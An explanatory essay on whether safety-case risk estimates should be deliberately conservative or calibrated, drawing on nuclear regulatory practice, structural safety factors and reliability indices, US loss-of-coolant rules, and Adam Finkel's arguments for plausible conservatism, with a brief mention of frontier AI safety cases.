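# Conservative and calibrated risk estimates in safety cases for engineering and AI

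## Safety cases, risk estimates and what "conservative" means

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, petrochemical works and military equipment, usually before a major decision such as whether to build or start up a plant. Many safety cases rely on an estimate of how likely something is to fail, and engineers often set these estimates high to be safe, which they call conservatism. Other analysts think that estimates should be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities should match observed frequencies, and that caution belongs in the design, in the decision rule, or in a bound that the reader can recognise as a bound.

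Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes what it expects of a safety case in *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors published in June 2026. Under the guide, the company with the legal duty for a plant owns the case, whoever drafts it. Operators and maintenance crews take their limits and inspection schedules from the case, managers use it to make decisions, and the regulator may assess it before letting the company go ahead. A single number in the document can therefore have several kinds of reader with different needs. AI developers have also taken an interest in the format. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case whose objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below 1 in 10 million a year.

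### How a failure probability gets into the argument

ONR expects claims to be traceable through arguments to evidence. For example, one claim might be that a reactor's cooling system will carry away the heat after an emergency shutdown. The argument might be that a pump will start on demand, and the evidence might be test records. To put a number on the claim, an analyst draws a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted outcome (no cooling) and branches down into the failures that could cause it. The branches stop at basic events such as "pump A failed", where the analyst has data and no reason to go further. The *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2013, includes a small fault tree with five pumps at the ends of its branches.

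The analyst then combines these probabilities into an estimate for the whole system. For the pump, the relevant figure is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when the plant needs it. If the plant needs the pump once in ten years and the pump fails 1 time in 1,000, the pump will fail when needed about once in 10,000 years. If the pump fails 1 time in 100, the result is once in 1,000 years. Anyone who compares that result with a safety target is also judging, perhaps unknowingly, the analyst's choice of figure for the pump.

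Idaho National Laboratory (INL) compiles industry-average failure data for US nuclear plants, and the NRC uses them in its risk models. An analyst can start from the industry average and adjust it using the plant's own history, which is called Bayesian updating. In an invented example, the industry data carry the same weight as 2 failures in 1,000 starts, and the plant's own pump has started 1,000 times without a failure. The updated estimate is 2 failures in 2,000 starts, or 1 in 1,000.

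### Best estimate of what?

After 2,000 starts, the pump's true failure probability could be 1 in 1,000, but other values are also possible, some more plausible than others. For failures on demand, INL describes this spread with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The invented pump's distribution is Beta(2, 1,998), where the first number stands for failures and the second for successes. The curve is lopsided because the probability cannot be below zero but could be much higher than 1 in 1,000. An analyst can get a single number from the curve in several ways.

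| Figure read off the curve | Value | Chance that the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mode (the most plausible single value) | 1 in 2,000 | 74% |
| Median (equal chances on either side) | about 1 in 1,200 | 50% |
| Mean (the average, weighted by plausibility) | 1 in 1,000 | 41% |
| 95th percentile | about 1 in 420 | 5% |

An analyst could call any of the first three a best estimate. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators for their own analysts, acknowledges this ambiguity and favours the mean. The NRC prefers to avoid the term in probabilistic work. In its glossary, it warns that people sometimes mistakenly use "best estimate" for a mean, and reserves the term for calculations that use the most realistic assumptions available, with no bias either way. But one page earlier, the glossary's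 entry on Bayesian analysis uses "best estimate" as another name for the result of the updating. With usage this inconsistent, someone reading another organisation's safety case is unlikely to guess which average the term refers to.

Here, a best estimate is the estimate that the evidence supports, with no deliberate bias. For the pump, this is the mean, because the chance that the pump fails the next time the plant needs it is the average of all its possible failure probabilities, each weighted by its plausibility. An analyst who reported the mode for a thousand pumps like this one would see about twice as many failures as predicted, even without having been optimistic about the evidence for any of them.

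The gap between these estimates widens with less evidence. If the analyst has only half the record, with 1 failure in 1,000 starts, the mean stays at 1 in 1,000, but the 95th percentile rises to about 3 in 1,000 and the mode drops to zero, which would mean the pump never fails. Distributions in real plants can be much more skewed. In the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's figures for 10,000 consignments of waste, the mean radioactivity is 0.3 gigabecquerels, the 99th percentile is 3.4, and the highest so far is 29, roughly a hundred times the mean.

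Risk estimates are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. Demonstrating calibration takes a large set of estimates. A pump with a true failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per start still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 starts without a failure, so a clean record for one pump proves little. If an analyst rates 100 components at 1 in 1,000 each, and each then faces 1,000 demands, about 100 failures should occur in total. Twenty failures would suggest that the ratings were too high, and 400 that they were too low.

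A conservative estimate is one that an analyst chooses because it is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. In the Forum's example, the best estimate of a worker's radiation dose in an accident is 15 millisieverts, and the conservative estimate is 60. The pump's mean is also more likely to be too high than too low (59% against 41%), but it is not a conservative estimate, because the analyst did not choose it for that reason and the imbalance comes only from the skewed distribution. An inflated estimate is a conservative estimate that someone presents as a best estimate, so the reader cannot tell how far it is above what the evidence supports.

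### Four practices that share a name

"Conservative" can describe at least four different things an engineer or analyst might do about the pump, only one of which changes the pump itself.

The engineer can strengthen the system by adding a safety margin, which is spare capacity or distance between the system's expected state and a limit. Suppose a second, identical pump is installed next to the first, and either can carry the full flow. If the pumps failed independently, both would fail once in a million demands. That figure is too low to believe, because one cause can stop both pumps. The NRC gives the example of bad fuel oil that keeps two emergency diesel generators from starting. If one pump failure in twenty has a cause that also stops the other pump, the pair fails on about 1 demand in 20,000. The second pump makes the plant safer and lowers the reported probability, but the new figure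 is still a best estimate, as the old one was.

Choosing pessimistic inputs changes the risk estimate but not the hardware. Suppose such a pump fails on 10 of every 10,000 demands, with five failures starting in the motor, three in a valve and two in the circuit breaker. The analyst does not know how dirty the water will be, so she uses a valve figure of 13 in 10,000 from a plant with a silted intake. This raises the reported total to 20 in 10,000, or 1 in 500. A reader who finds the valve figure and the reason for it in the list of assumptions can restore the original. The Forum gives two reasons for using pessimistic inputs, real uncertainty and convenience. An analyst might, for convenience, treat every radioactive source in a store as if it were the strongest one, so that a single calculation covers them all. The NRC calls the extreme version a bounding analysis, in which the analyst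 sets the pump's failure probability to 1 and checks whether the plant is still acceptable. If it is, the analyst does not need to estimate the pump's actual failure probability.

Reporting an upper bound, labelled as one, also doesn't change the pump. The report keeps the best estimate of 1 in 1,000 and adds that, with 95% probability, the true figure is below 1 in 420. An upper bound with confidence consists of a value that the risk is claimed not to exceed and the probability that the claim is right. Without the 95%, a reader can't tell how cautious the 1 in 420 figure is.

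An analyst can also raise the final figure without saying so. Suppose the evidence supports 1 in 1,000, but the analyst feels uneasy and enters 1 in 100 as the "best estimate". The pump hasn't changed, and a reader can't recover the original number from the page. The Forum objects to a mild form of this, in which an analyst calculates a dose of 19 millisieverts using demonstrably conservative methods, then raises it above the threshold of 20 because 19 seems too close.

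Estimates can also be inflated unintentionally. One British operator routinely produced worst-case and best-estimate accident doses, which differed by a factor of around 200 for internal doses. When the operator reviewed the assumptions, it found many conservatisms in the "best estimate", and the reviewers judged it conservative enough to serve as the cautious figure. This is why the Forum wants analysts to label each conservatism, though it admits they do not always do so. Without a label, a pessimistic valve figure can be mistaken for a best estimate and inflate the result.

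None of the three paper practices makes the pump more likely to start, but they can still change the plant because people act on the estimates. A manager who reads that the chance of failure is 1 in 100 may buy the second pump when a manager who reads 1 in 1,000 would not, and defenders of high estimates rely on this effect. But the first manager may also buy the pump before repairing another component whose uninflated estimate is 1 in 200.

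### The question and four answers to it

The usual reason for raising a risk estimate is that the people who build and run a system tend to think well of it. ONR's guide cites the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, in which 14 service personnel died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, criticised safety cases written to argue that an aircraft is safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe, and called them "self-fulfilling prophesies". ONR reprints his list of failings for its inspectors, and itself names a "good news culture" among the symptoms of a poor case.

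The Forum, by contrast, reports excessive conservatism in many current safety cases, so it gives more examples of that than of too little conservatism. It represents the companies that pay for the extra equipment, which is a reason to read its complaint with some care. But both complaints can be true, because a safety case can omit some faults and still use overly pessimistic numbers for the faults it includes. Raising those numbers further would not address the omitted faults. ONR wants "appropriate conservatism" without "excessive pessimism" but gives no formula for distinguishing them. Nuclear safety analysis uses conservative assumptions to show that a plant withstands a defined set of faults (design basis analysis) and best estimates to work out how often accidents will happen (probabilistic safety analysis).

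Should a safety analyst, then, answer the builders' optimism by deliberately raising the estimated probability of failure, or report a calibrated estimate and leave the caution to the design, the decision rule or a stated bound? There are four main positions:

- The analyst should err towards overestimation, because a risk figure that is too low can cost lives and one that is too high mostly costs money.
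- The analyst should report the best estimate, and the caution should come from the people who design the system and decide how much risk to accept.
- The analyst should find out how far similar estimates have missed in the past and correct the new one by that much, as some forecasters of building projects do to counter the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate the time and cost of their own projects even when they know that similar ones overran.
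- The analyst should claim only an upper bound, state the probability that the claim is right, and let the reader reason from both.

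## Where engineers put their safety margins

Engineers dealt with uncertainty long before anyone calculated a probability of failure, mainly by building things stronger than the expected load required. Because the structure itself has a safety margin, an analyst who later estimates the chance of collapse does not need to make the estimate cautious too. Design and risk estimation are harder to keep separate in a nuclear safety case, because one document contains both the calculations that determine what equipment the plant needs and those that estimate its risk. Regulators in Britain and the United States have therefore written rules about where analysts should be cautious and where they should be realistic.

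### Safety factors and partial factors

A safety factor is the strength of a part divided by the load the designer expects it to carry. For example, a steel rod might hold up one corner of a walkway. Across many such walkways, the heaviest load on the rod in its working life averages 120 kilonewtons (the weight of about 12 tonnes), and rods of this size break at 200 kilonewtons on average. The safety factor is 200 divided by 120, or 1.67. To get a factor of 2, the designer would order a thicker rod that breaks at 240 kilonewtons on average.

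That single factor has to cover weak steel, unexpected crowds, mistakes in the calculation and anything else that might go wrong. Modern design codes split it into partial factors. The designer starts from a deliberately low characteristic strength and a deliberately high characteristic load. In the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, the characteristic strength of a material is normally the value that 95% of samples exceed. The designer divides the strength by one factor, multiplies the load by another, and checks that the strength still exceeds the load. Separate factors allow a smaller margin on a load that engineers know well, such as the walkway's own weight, than on a crowd or a gale.

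Suppose the strength of the thinner rod and the load each have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. About 95% of such rods are stronger than 167, and 95% of the loads are below 153. If the code divides that strength by 1.1 and multiplies that load by 1.15, the designer compares a strength of 152 with a load of 176, and the rod fails. The thicker rod, whose strength has a standard deviation of 24, passes with 182 against 176. Nobody expects a load of 176, and a designer whose rod passes still doesn't know how likely it is to break.

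### The reliability index

To estimate that probability, the engineer goes back to the averages and the spreads and calculates a reliability index, usually written β:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The numerator is the rod's average spare capacity, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that spare capacity if strength and load vary independently. The index is the number of standard deviations between the average case and the point where the rod breaks. If strength and load both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, each value of the index corresponds to one probability of failure.

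| Rod | Strength (standard deviation) | Load (standard deviation) | Safety factor | Index | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinner | 200 (20) | 120 (20) | 1.67 | 2.83 | 0.0023, or 1 in 430 |
| Thicker | 240 (24) | 120 (20) | 2.00 | 3.84 | 0.00006, or 1 in 16,000 |
| Thinner, with a more variable load | 200 (20) | 120 (40) | 1.67 | 1.79 | 0.037, or 1 in 27 |

For the thinner rod, the average spare capacity is 80 and its standard deviation is √(400 + 400), or 28.3, so the average is 2.83 standard deviations above zero. Making the rod 20% stronger reduces the probability of failure almost fortyfold. As with the second pump, the estimate falls because the system is better. If an uneasy analyst also reported a failure probability of 1 in 430 for the thicker rod, the client would conclude that the extra steel had not made the rod safer.

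The cautious values from the design check don't belong in this formula. If an analyst uses the thicker rod's characteristic strength and the characteristic load in place of the two means, the index drops to 1.52 and the probability of failure rises to about 6%, a thousand times what the evidence supports.

The two methods are connected because code committees can use a target reliability index to choose partial factors, so that a designer who does only the simple check still ends up near the intended reliability. For ordinary buildings, the Eurocodes recommend an index of at least 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

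### Hazards that nobody modelled

Some defenders of safety factors think the reliability index leaves out much of what the margin is for. In *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011), Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson, philosophers who study engineering, accept that probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures. But they argue that engineers also face dangers to which no one can assign a meaningful probability, and that safety factors are indispensable against those.

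Suppose the walkway's supplier sometimes delivers the wrong grade of steel, which is 40% weaker, and nobody has thought of this. With the wrong steel, the thinner rod breaks half the time and the thicker one about one time in six. The extra thickness helps even though no one planned for a bad delivery. But the calculated probability of failure is too low. If 1 rod in 1,000 is made of the wrong steel, the thicker rod's chance of failure is about 1 in 4,400, nearly four times the calculated figure, even though the analyst handled every listed input correctly.

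Engineers who prefer probabilistic design can reply that a safety factor gives an unknown amount of protection. In the table, the same factor of 1.67 gives a failure probability of 1 in 430 or 1 in 27, depending on how much the load varies. A designer who applies one factor everywhere will waste steel in some places and leave others weak. Proponents of probabilistic design can also say that once someone thinks of the possibility of getting the wrong steel, they can add it to the model, and may then find that testing each delivery is cheaper than thickening every rod. Many use the index only to compare designs calculated on the same basis, without treating 1 in 16,000 as a prediction, and rely on inspection and supervision to catch gross errors.

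This reply is convincing on how to distribute a margin, but it doesn't remove the need for one, because an analyst can't add a hazard to the model before someone has thought of it. Extra strength doesn't protect against everything either. A thicker rod doesn't help if its anchor pulls out of the ceiling, and spare capacity can create new hazards. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum describes a tank of self-heating radioactive liquor whose designers provided four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquor they expected. In operation, the liquor became too cold, so the operators shut off two of the coils. If a disused coil had developed a leak, it could have filled with liquor, which would have flowed out past the shielding when someone reopened the coil. A periodic safety review found the problem before it caused any unusual dose rates.

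Doorn and Hansson's argument supports building extra capacity into the structure. It is a much weaker reason to raise the estimated probability of failure, because an analyst who doesn't know the hazard has no basis for choosing how much to raise it.

### Conservative for design, realistic for risk

British nuclear practice uses both approaches, each in its own analysis. The rules are in the Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use to judge safety cases. The current edition dates from 2014 and was revised in January 2020.

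Design basis analysis, much like the partial-factor check, uses deliberately unfavourable assumptions. If a cooling pump is lost, for example, the analyst assumes that one of the safety measures also fails and that ordinary equipment doesn't help. The analyst also assumes that maintenance has taken as much equipment out of service as the operating rules allow, and that the plant starts from the worst permitted state. The results are then compared with fixed rules rather than used to calculate an overall risk.

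ONR also wants evidence that there is no "cliff edge", where a slightly worse fault would have disproportionately worse consequences. In the Forum's example, a liquid at the top of its possible range of radioactivity heats itself significantly, which creates new ways for an accident to develop. An analyst who used the average radioactivity would miss those accidents. The Forum does not ask for every input to be pessimistic, because combining pessimistic inputs produces extreme results. *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses* (Jamali, 2015) proposes the mean as a reasonably conservative value.

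ONR asks for best-estimate methods and data in probabilistic safety analysis as far as possible. Where that isn't practicable, the analyst may make a conservative assumption but should test how much it affects the result. EDF Energy does the same in a safety report for a British reactor. Its probabilistic study uses best-estimate data for the plant's starting conditions and component availability.

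One reason for the different treatment is that probabilistic analysis has to rank risks. ONR wants designers to notice if one class of accident contributes a disproportionate share of the total risk, such as a tenth or more. Using pessimistic estimates for fires and realistic ones for floods would distort that ranking.

ONR gives another reason in its draft of the next edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The limits of tolerable risk, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker, came from actual industrial data, so only a realistic estimate is directly comparable with them. The Forum shows how easily an analyst can produce an unrealistic one. A common formula for the risk to a worker assumes that each person is present for every accident in the facility. But a facility that runs in shifts typically needs five workers to keep one there at all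 times, so this assumption alone overstates a shift worker's risk about fivefold.

Even within design basis analysis, ONR normally wants best estimates of how often each fault starts, except for natural hazards. Analysts use this frequency to decide whether a fault needs the full conservative treatment, and they may leave out internal faults that start less than about once in 100,000 years. ONR limits the treatment to certain faults so that the constraints on building and running a plant are not "unduly onerous".

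The frequency also determines which dose limit applies. In the ONR draft, workers' doses after the safety systems have operated should stay below these levels:

| How often the fault starts | Dose level for people on the site |
|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 20 millisieverts |
| Between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years | 200 millisieverts |
| Between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years | 500 millisieverts |

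Suppose the best estimate is that a fault starts once in 2,000 years, and a conservative calculation puts the dose at 60 millisieverts. The plant passes because the dose is below 200 millisieverts, the level for faults of that frequency. If the analyst also multiplies the frequency by ten to be safe, the level drops to 20 and the plant fails. The dose already includes an allowance for uncertainty, and the inflated frequency moves the fault into a stricter category without any new evidence.

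Natural hazards are an exception because, as ONR notes, the data on the most extreme events are uncertain. A few centuries of flood records provide little evidence about a flood that comes once in 10,000 years. Analysts use a conservative frequency for natural hazards in design basis analysis, but ONR wants a justified best estimate in probabilistic analysis. The same earthquake can therefore have two different frequencies in one safety case, and a reader who uses the conservative one in a calculation that needs a best estimate will make that calculation conservative too.

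A best estimate still has to follow the evidence. The Forum describes an author who learned of two fires in a facility in the previous ten years, argued that new precautions would prevent any more, and entered a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Based on the record alone, the frequency would be about 1 in 5 a year, 2,000 times higher. The precautions may have helped, but the author had no experience to support an improvement of that size. Correcting the figure would raise the estimated risk, but this would be calibration rather than conservatism.

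The two analyses are not completely separate. In its guidance on probabilistic analysis, ONR says that even best-estimate data may need "some conservatism" when uncertainty is high, to avoid unjustifiable optimism. An analyst who adds this conservatism without recording it will produce an inflated estimate.

ONR also asks for caution when inspectors make decisions. If an estimate only just meets a numerical target, ONR tells inspectors to take a pessimistic view of it and to avoid arguments about refining the data to reduce it slightly. The analyst therefore doesn't need to add an allowance for borderline cases, and if the analyst and the inspector both add one, they count the same uncertainty twice.

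For the most hazardous plants, ONR also requires a third kind of analysis, severe accident analysis, which allows for the possibility that the other two are wrong or incomplete. Of the three, it comes closest to answering Doorn and Hansson's concern. The analyst assumes that the plant is already badly damaged, whatever the cause, and works out what could still limit the harm. The estimates are normally realistic here too, partly because emergency crews need to know how an accident would probably develop. At older plants, this analysis has led to better emergency power supplies for long losses of grid electricity, and these would help even in an accident that no one had included in a fault tree.

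The new edition would keep this division but reduce conservatism in places. ONR (2026) argues that better monitoring and analysis now allow engineers to understand plants well with fewer cautious assumptions. The draft would let analysts use less conservative assumptions in design basis analysis for rarer accident sequences, and best estimates, where appropriate, for those with frequencies near 1 in 10 million a year. ONR also suggests that analysts consider how conservatisms add up across the design and the analysis. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR plans to publish the final text by the end of the year.

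### From prescribed assumptions to best estimate plus uncertainty

US regulators originally wrote the conservatism into the calculation. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the emergency cooling system has to stop the fuel from overheating. The regulation 10 CFR 50.46 limits the temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). *Appendix K to Part 50* prescribes features of the model that companies use to calculate that temperature. The analyst normally assumes that the reactor had been running continuously at 1.02 times its licensed power, and also assumes that radioactive decay in the fuel produces 1.2 times the heat given in a 1971 standard.

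Analyses from different companies are easier to check because they all use the same cautious assumptions. But the results don't show how far the calculated temperature is above the one an engineer would expect, or how likely the real temperature is to exceed the limit.

The NRC loosened the method in steps. According to the NRC's *Item C-4 Statistical Methods ECCS Analysis*, its staff told the Commission in 1983 that they intended to let companies use statistical analysis of uncertainty to justify relaxing any conservative assumption that was not required. After considerable new research on reactor cooling, the NRC (1988) changed the rule itself, effective 17 October 1988. Companies could keep using Appendix K or use a realistic model and quantify its uncertainty, an approach now known as best estimate plus uncertainty. Under the current rule in the eCFR, a company that chooses the realistic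 model must show "a high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. In practice, this means a probability of at least 95%. NRC guidance also calls for evidence that the model describes the reactor realistically.

In one common version of the method, the analyst runs the computer model 59 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs, such as the reactor's power and the heat from decay, at random from their distributions. The analyst takes the highest temperature as the upper bound. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The analyst can therefore be about 95% confident that the highest result is above the 95th percentile.

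In a hypothetical case, the 59 runs average 900°C and the highest is 1,050°C, while an Appendix K calculation gives 1,150°C. All three are below the limit, but from the first two a reader can see the expected temperature and how much room is left after allowing for uncertainty. But the stated confidence covers only the uncertainties the analyst sampled. If the model leaves out a physical process, so do all 59 runs. The NRC kept the temperature limit when it changed the rule in 1988, so any margin between that limit and serious fuel damage remained.

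The NRC later applied a similar principle to probabilistic analysis in a policy statement of August 1995. It asked for the analyses behind its decisions to be as realistic as practicable, and it planned to use them to reduce unnecessary conservatism in its requirements. It kept its deterministic rules and defence in depth (several layers of protection in case one fails), and intended probabilistic estimates to complement them.

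Plants were slow to adopt the realistic cooling models, and in 2000 the NRC noted that most cooling evaluations still used Appendix K. By then, plant owners were instead trying to reduce individual conservative assumptions. The assumption of 102% power allowed for errors in measuring a reactor's power, and owners planned to install more accurate instruments that would justify a smaller allowance. On 30 September 1999, the NRC amended one plant's licence to allow a 1% increase in power. In 2000, it revised Appendix K so that other plants could assume less than 102% if they showed that their instruments were accurate enough. A plant that can measure its power to within 1% doesn't need a 2% allowance for measurement error, but owners used the difference to generate more electricity, so the full 2% could not be relied on as spare safety margin.

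The NRC is now reconsidering conservatism across its licensing rules. On 1 July 2026, it proposed a rule with 17 measures. According to Power Magazine, these include risk-informed alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements. In the announcement, NRC chairman Ho Nieh criticised existing regulations for failing to keep pace with new technology and the country's energy needs. If companies adopt those alternatives, more decisions will depend directly on estimated risks, and fewer fixed requirements will protect against errors in those estimates.

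## The case for erring towards overestimation

In the late 1980s, critics of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) complained that it used unreasonable worst cases to estimate cancer risk from pollution, and the agency began to lower some of its estimates. Adam Finkel, a specialist in environmental health, defended the cautious estimates in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989). He later turned this defence into a principle in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994). He wrote the appendix for the members of the council's committee who shared his view. The committee as a whole did not endorse the principle and printed an opposing appendix after his.

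Finkel argues that an uncertain risk estimate should lean high, as long as it stays within what scientists consider plausible. An analyst who is uncertain about a risk still has to choose a figure for it. If the figure is too low, people may die, and if it is too high, someone spends too much money. In his view, the public would rather overspend than let people die. Finkel was writing about pollutants, but the same argument applies to the risk of a cooling pump failing.

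### Why someone has to choose a figure

Regulators can't wait for more data the way scientists can, because waiting, as Finkel argues in the National Academies appendix, amounts to deciding that the present balance between spending and risk is right. Similarly, if a plant manager puts off a decision about a second pump, the plant runs with one pump in the meantime.

The analyst could report the whole distribution instead of choosing a single figure. The National Research Council committee wanted the EPA to calculate a distribution for each risk, as Finkel had recommended in 1989. But the committee expected managers to keep using single figures, so someone would still have to pick one from the distribution.

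Finkel argues that no such choice is free of value judgments. His article corrects nine "misperceptions" about conservatism, including the ideas that a chain of cautious assumptions must give an absurd result and that cautious estimates are biased while central ones are neutral. In one example, an uncertain quantity has a median of 10, a mode of 0.75, a mean of 36.5 and a 95th percentile of 141. An analyst who reports the mode tries to be exactly right as often as possible and ignores the size of any error. An analyst who reports the median treats errors in either direction as equally bad, and one who reports the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate.

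This is a good reason to distrust anyone who presents a mode or a median as a purely scientific result. It is less convincing against the mean, because someone betting on whether the pump will start next time would use its mean failure probability of 1 in 1,000 without needing a view on how bad a failure would be.

Finkel also argues against using the most likely value because a small accident in the data can change it enormously. He discusses two laboratories whose animal tests differ by a single tumour. The most likely estimate of the cancer risk at a low dose is about 1 in 1.7 million from one test and 1 in 10,000 from the other, while the upper confidence limits differ by only 25%. The upper limit's stability matters when a regulator has only one test to go on, though a stable figure can still be much too high.

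### The cost ratio and the airport

Decision theory says exactly how far an estimate should lean if the cost of an error grows in proportion to its size. Suppose each unit of underestimation costs u and each unit of overestimation costs o. Raising the figure by one small step saves u per unit if the true value is higher and costs o per unit if it is lower. It is worth raising the figure until the two balance:

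u × (chance that the true value is higher) = o × (chance that the true value is lower)

The two chances add up to 1, so the true value has a u/(u + o) chance of being lower than the best figure, which makes that figure the u/(u + o) quantile. This is the 90th percentile if underestimation is nine times as bad as overestimation, and the median if they are equally bad.

Finkel illustrates the idea with a trip to the airport. In 1993, an industry coalition compared the EPA's estimates to exaggerated predictions of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport, near Washington. Finkel replied that a traveller would want a conservative prediction, because arriving ten minutes late is much worse than arriving ten minutes early. Suppose the journey time is normally distributed, with a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. If each minute late is nine times as bad as each minute early,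 the traveller should allow 73 minutes.

How far to overestimate depends on how the loss changes with the size of the error, as well as on the ratio of the losses from underestimating and overestimating. A traveller who arrives one minute after the plane leaves has missed it, as has one who arrives twenty minutes after. If missing it is as bad as eight hours of waiting, however late she is, she should allow about 84 minutes. Similarly, overestimating a pump's failure probability costs the plant the full price of a second pump if it changes the manager's decision, and nothing if the manager would have bought one anyway.

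For the invented pump, a cost ratio of nine to one gives a figure of about 1 in 510. Conversely, any reported figure implies a cost ratio. The mean, 1 in 1,000, implies a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. An analyst who enters 1 in 100 because she feels uneasy is acting as if an underestimate were about 25 million times as costly as an overestimate. If she doesn't trust the distribution, she should widen it, which would usually raise the best estimate too.

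The usual reply to Finkel is that these consequences should be weighed in the decision rather than in the estimate, and the traveller's 73 minutes is indeed a decision about when to leave. In the National Academies appendix, he answers that a manager who sees only central estimates can't tell what to guard against. He argues that adding the same safety factor to every central estimate would give too much protection in some cases and too little in others.

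### Lives, money and public preference

Underestimating a risk plausibly does more harm, usually, than overestimating it, because a company can recover from buying a pump it didn't need, but nobody can reverse a death. But wasted money can lead to deaths too. Some economists argue that richer societies are safer, so heavy spending on regulation harms health. Finkel considers the data behind this claim controversial and the effect indirect. More immediately, overestimating one risk can take money from a more urgent repair.

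Finkel himself thinks it is a strong objection that conservative assumptions can make regulators rank risks in the wrong order. In a shorter version of his 1989 article, he describes the assumption that someone lives at the boundary of a hazardous waste site and is downwind of it all day. At one site, where nobody lives near the boundary, this assumption gives a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. At another, where it is nearly true, it gives 1 in 100,000. A regulator would probably clean up the first site before the second, even though its true risk could be lower.

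His partial remedy, in the appendix, is to apply roughly the same stated level of caution to every risk and to calculate separate central estimates for ranking. Nuclear practice similarly keeps cautious figures for design separate from realistic ones for comparing risks. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* concludes that conservative estimates protect people under some reasonable assumptions but not under others.

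Finkel's evidence that the public prefers to err on the side of spending comes mainly from laws and court rulings. The Clean Air Act has long required standards with "an ample margin of safety to protect public health". In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court said that the law required action to prevent harm even when the regulator was not certain that harm would follow. This is good evidence that Congress wanted caution about air pollution, but it doesn't establish whether the cost ratio should be two to one or a hundred to one, and Finkel accepts that reasonable people may differ widely about the ratio.

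The legal evidence also doesn't establish that caution should go into the risk estimate. In a 1987 ruling that Finkel quotes, the court said the EPA could set the permitted level of a pollutant below the level it had previously found to be safe. This adds caution to the rule without changing the estimate. Finkel also cites structural engineering as a profession that guards against major errors, but structural engineers do this mainly by building safety margins into the structure.

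### When the median is far below the mean

Finkel also has a statistical argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Suppose the median estimate for a hazard is 1 death a year, with a 60% chance that this is right, a 20% chance that the true figure is 0.1, and a 20% chance that it is 10. The uncertainty is a factor of ten in each direction, but the mean is 2.62 deaths a year, because the high value is 9 above the median and the low value is only 0.9 below it.

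With a continuous distribution, the gap between the mean and the median can be much larger. Risk analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. If one standard error is a factor of F in either direction, the mean is e^(s²/2) times the median, where s is the natural logarithm of F. For a factor of 10, s is about 2.3 and the mean is about 14 times the median.

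| Standard error, as a factor | Mean, as a multiple of the median | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Chance that the true value is above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 14 | 21% |
| 10 | 14 | 44 | 12% |
| 25 | 180 | 200 | 5% |
| 50 | 2,100 | 620 | 3% |

At a factor of 25, the 95th percentile is barely higher than the mean, and at a factor of 50 it is much lower. An estimate can therefore have only a 5% chance of being too low and still understate the average harm. Finkel gives a similar example from measurements of indoor radon, a radioactive gas. The average level in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five exceeded it.

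This is a reason to report the mean instead of the median, but not to go above the mean. Finkel calls the mean the minimum that a risk-neutral decision-maker would need, and anyone who wants a higher figure has to return to the argument that underestimates do more harm than overestimates. The median has the smallest average error, so it is the best estimate when overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally harmful. But a manager weighing the price of a pump against the deaths it would prevent needs the expected number of deaths, which is calculated from the mean.

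For the invented pump, the mean is only about 20% above the median. When evidence is thin, the gap can be much larger, and the mean then depends on rare high values that the analyst knows little about. If she uses a standard error of a factor of 10 when the evidence supports a factor of 5, her mean is nearly four times too high. The formula also fails for large probabilities. It gives a mean above 1 when the median failure probability is 1 in 10 and the standard error is a factor of 10.

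Finkel argues that an analyst has to explore the pessimistic end of the range before she can calculate a mean. He is right, but the pessimistic values are then inputs to the mean, and she does not need to report one of them instead.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Sometimes the uncertainty is about which theory is correct. For example, scientists may disagree about whether a chemical has a threshold dose below which it does no harm. Finkel proposes that the EPA find out which theories knowledgeable scientists consider plausible and use the one that gives the highest risk estimate. The agency would change theories when scientists generally agreed there was persuasive evidence that a different one was the most cautious plausible theory.

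Under Finkel's proposal, analysts would calculate the uncertainty that remained within the chosen theory, and the manager would openly decide how much caution to apply. The EPA would check its results against real-world data where it could, and would tell readers that its estimates were deliberately high. The proposal therefore doesn't support misleading readers with inflated estimates.

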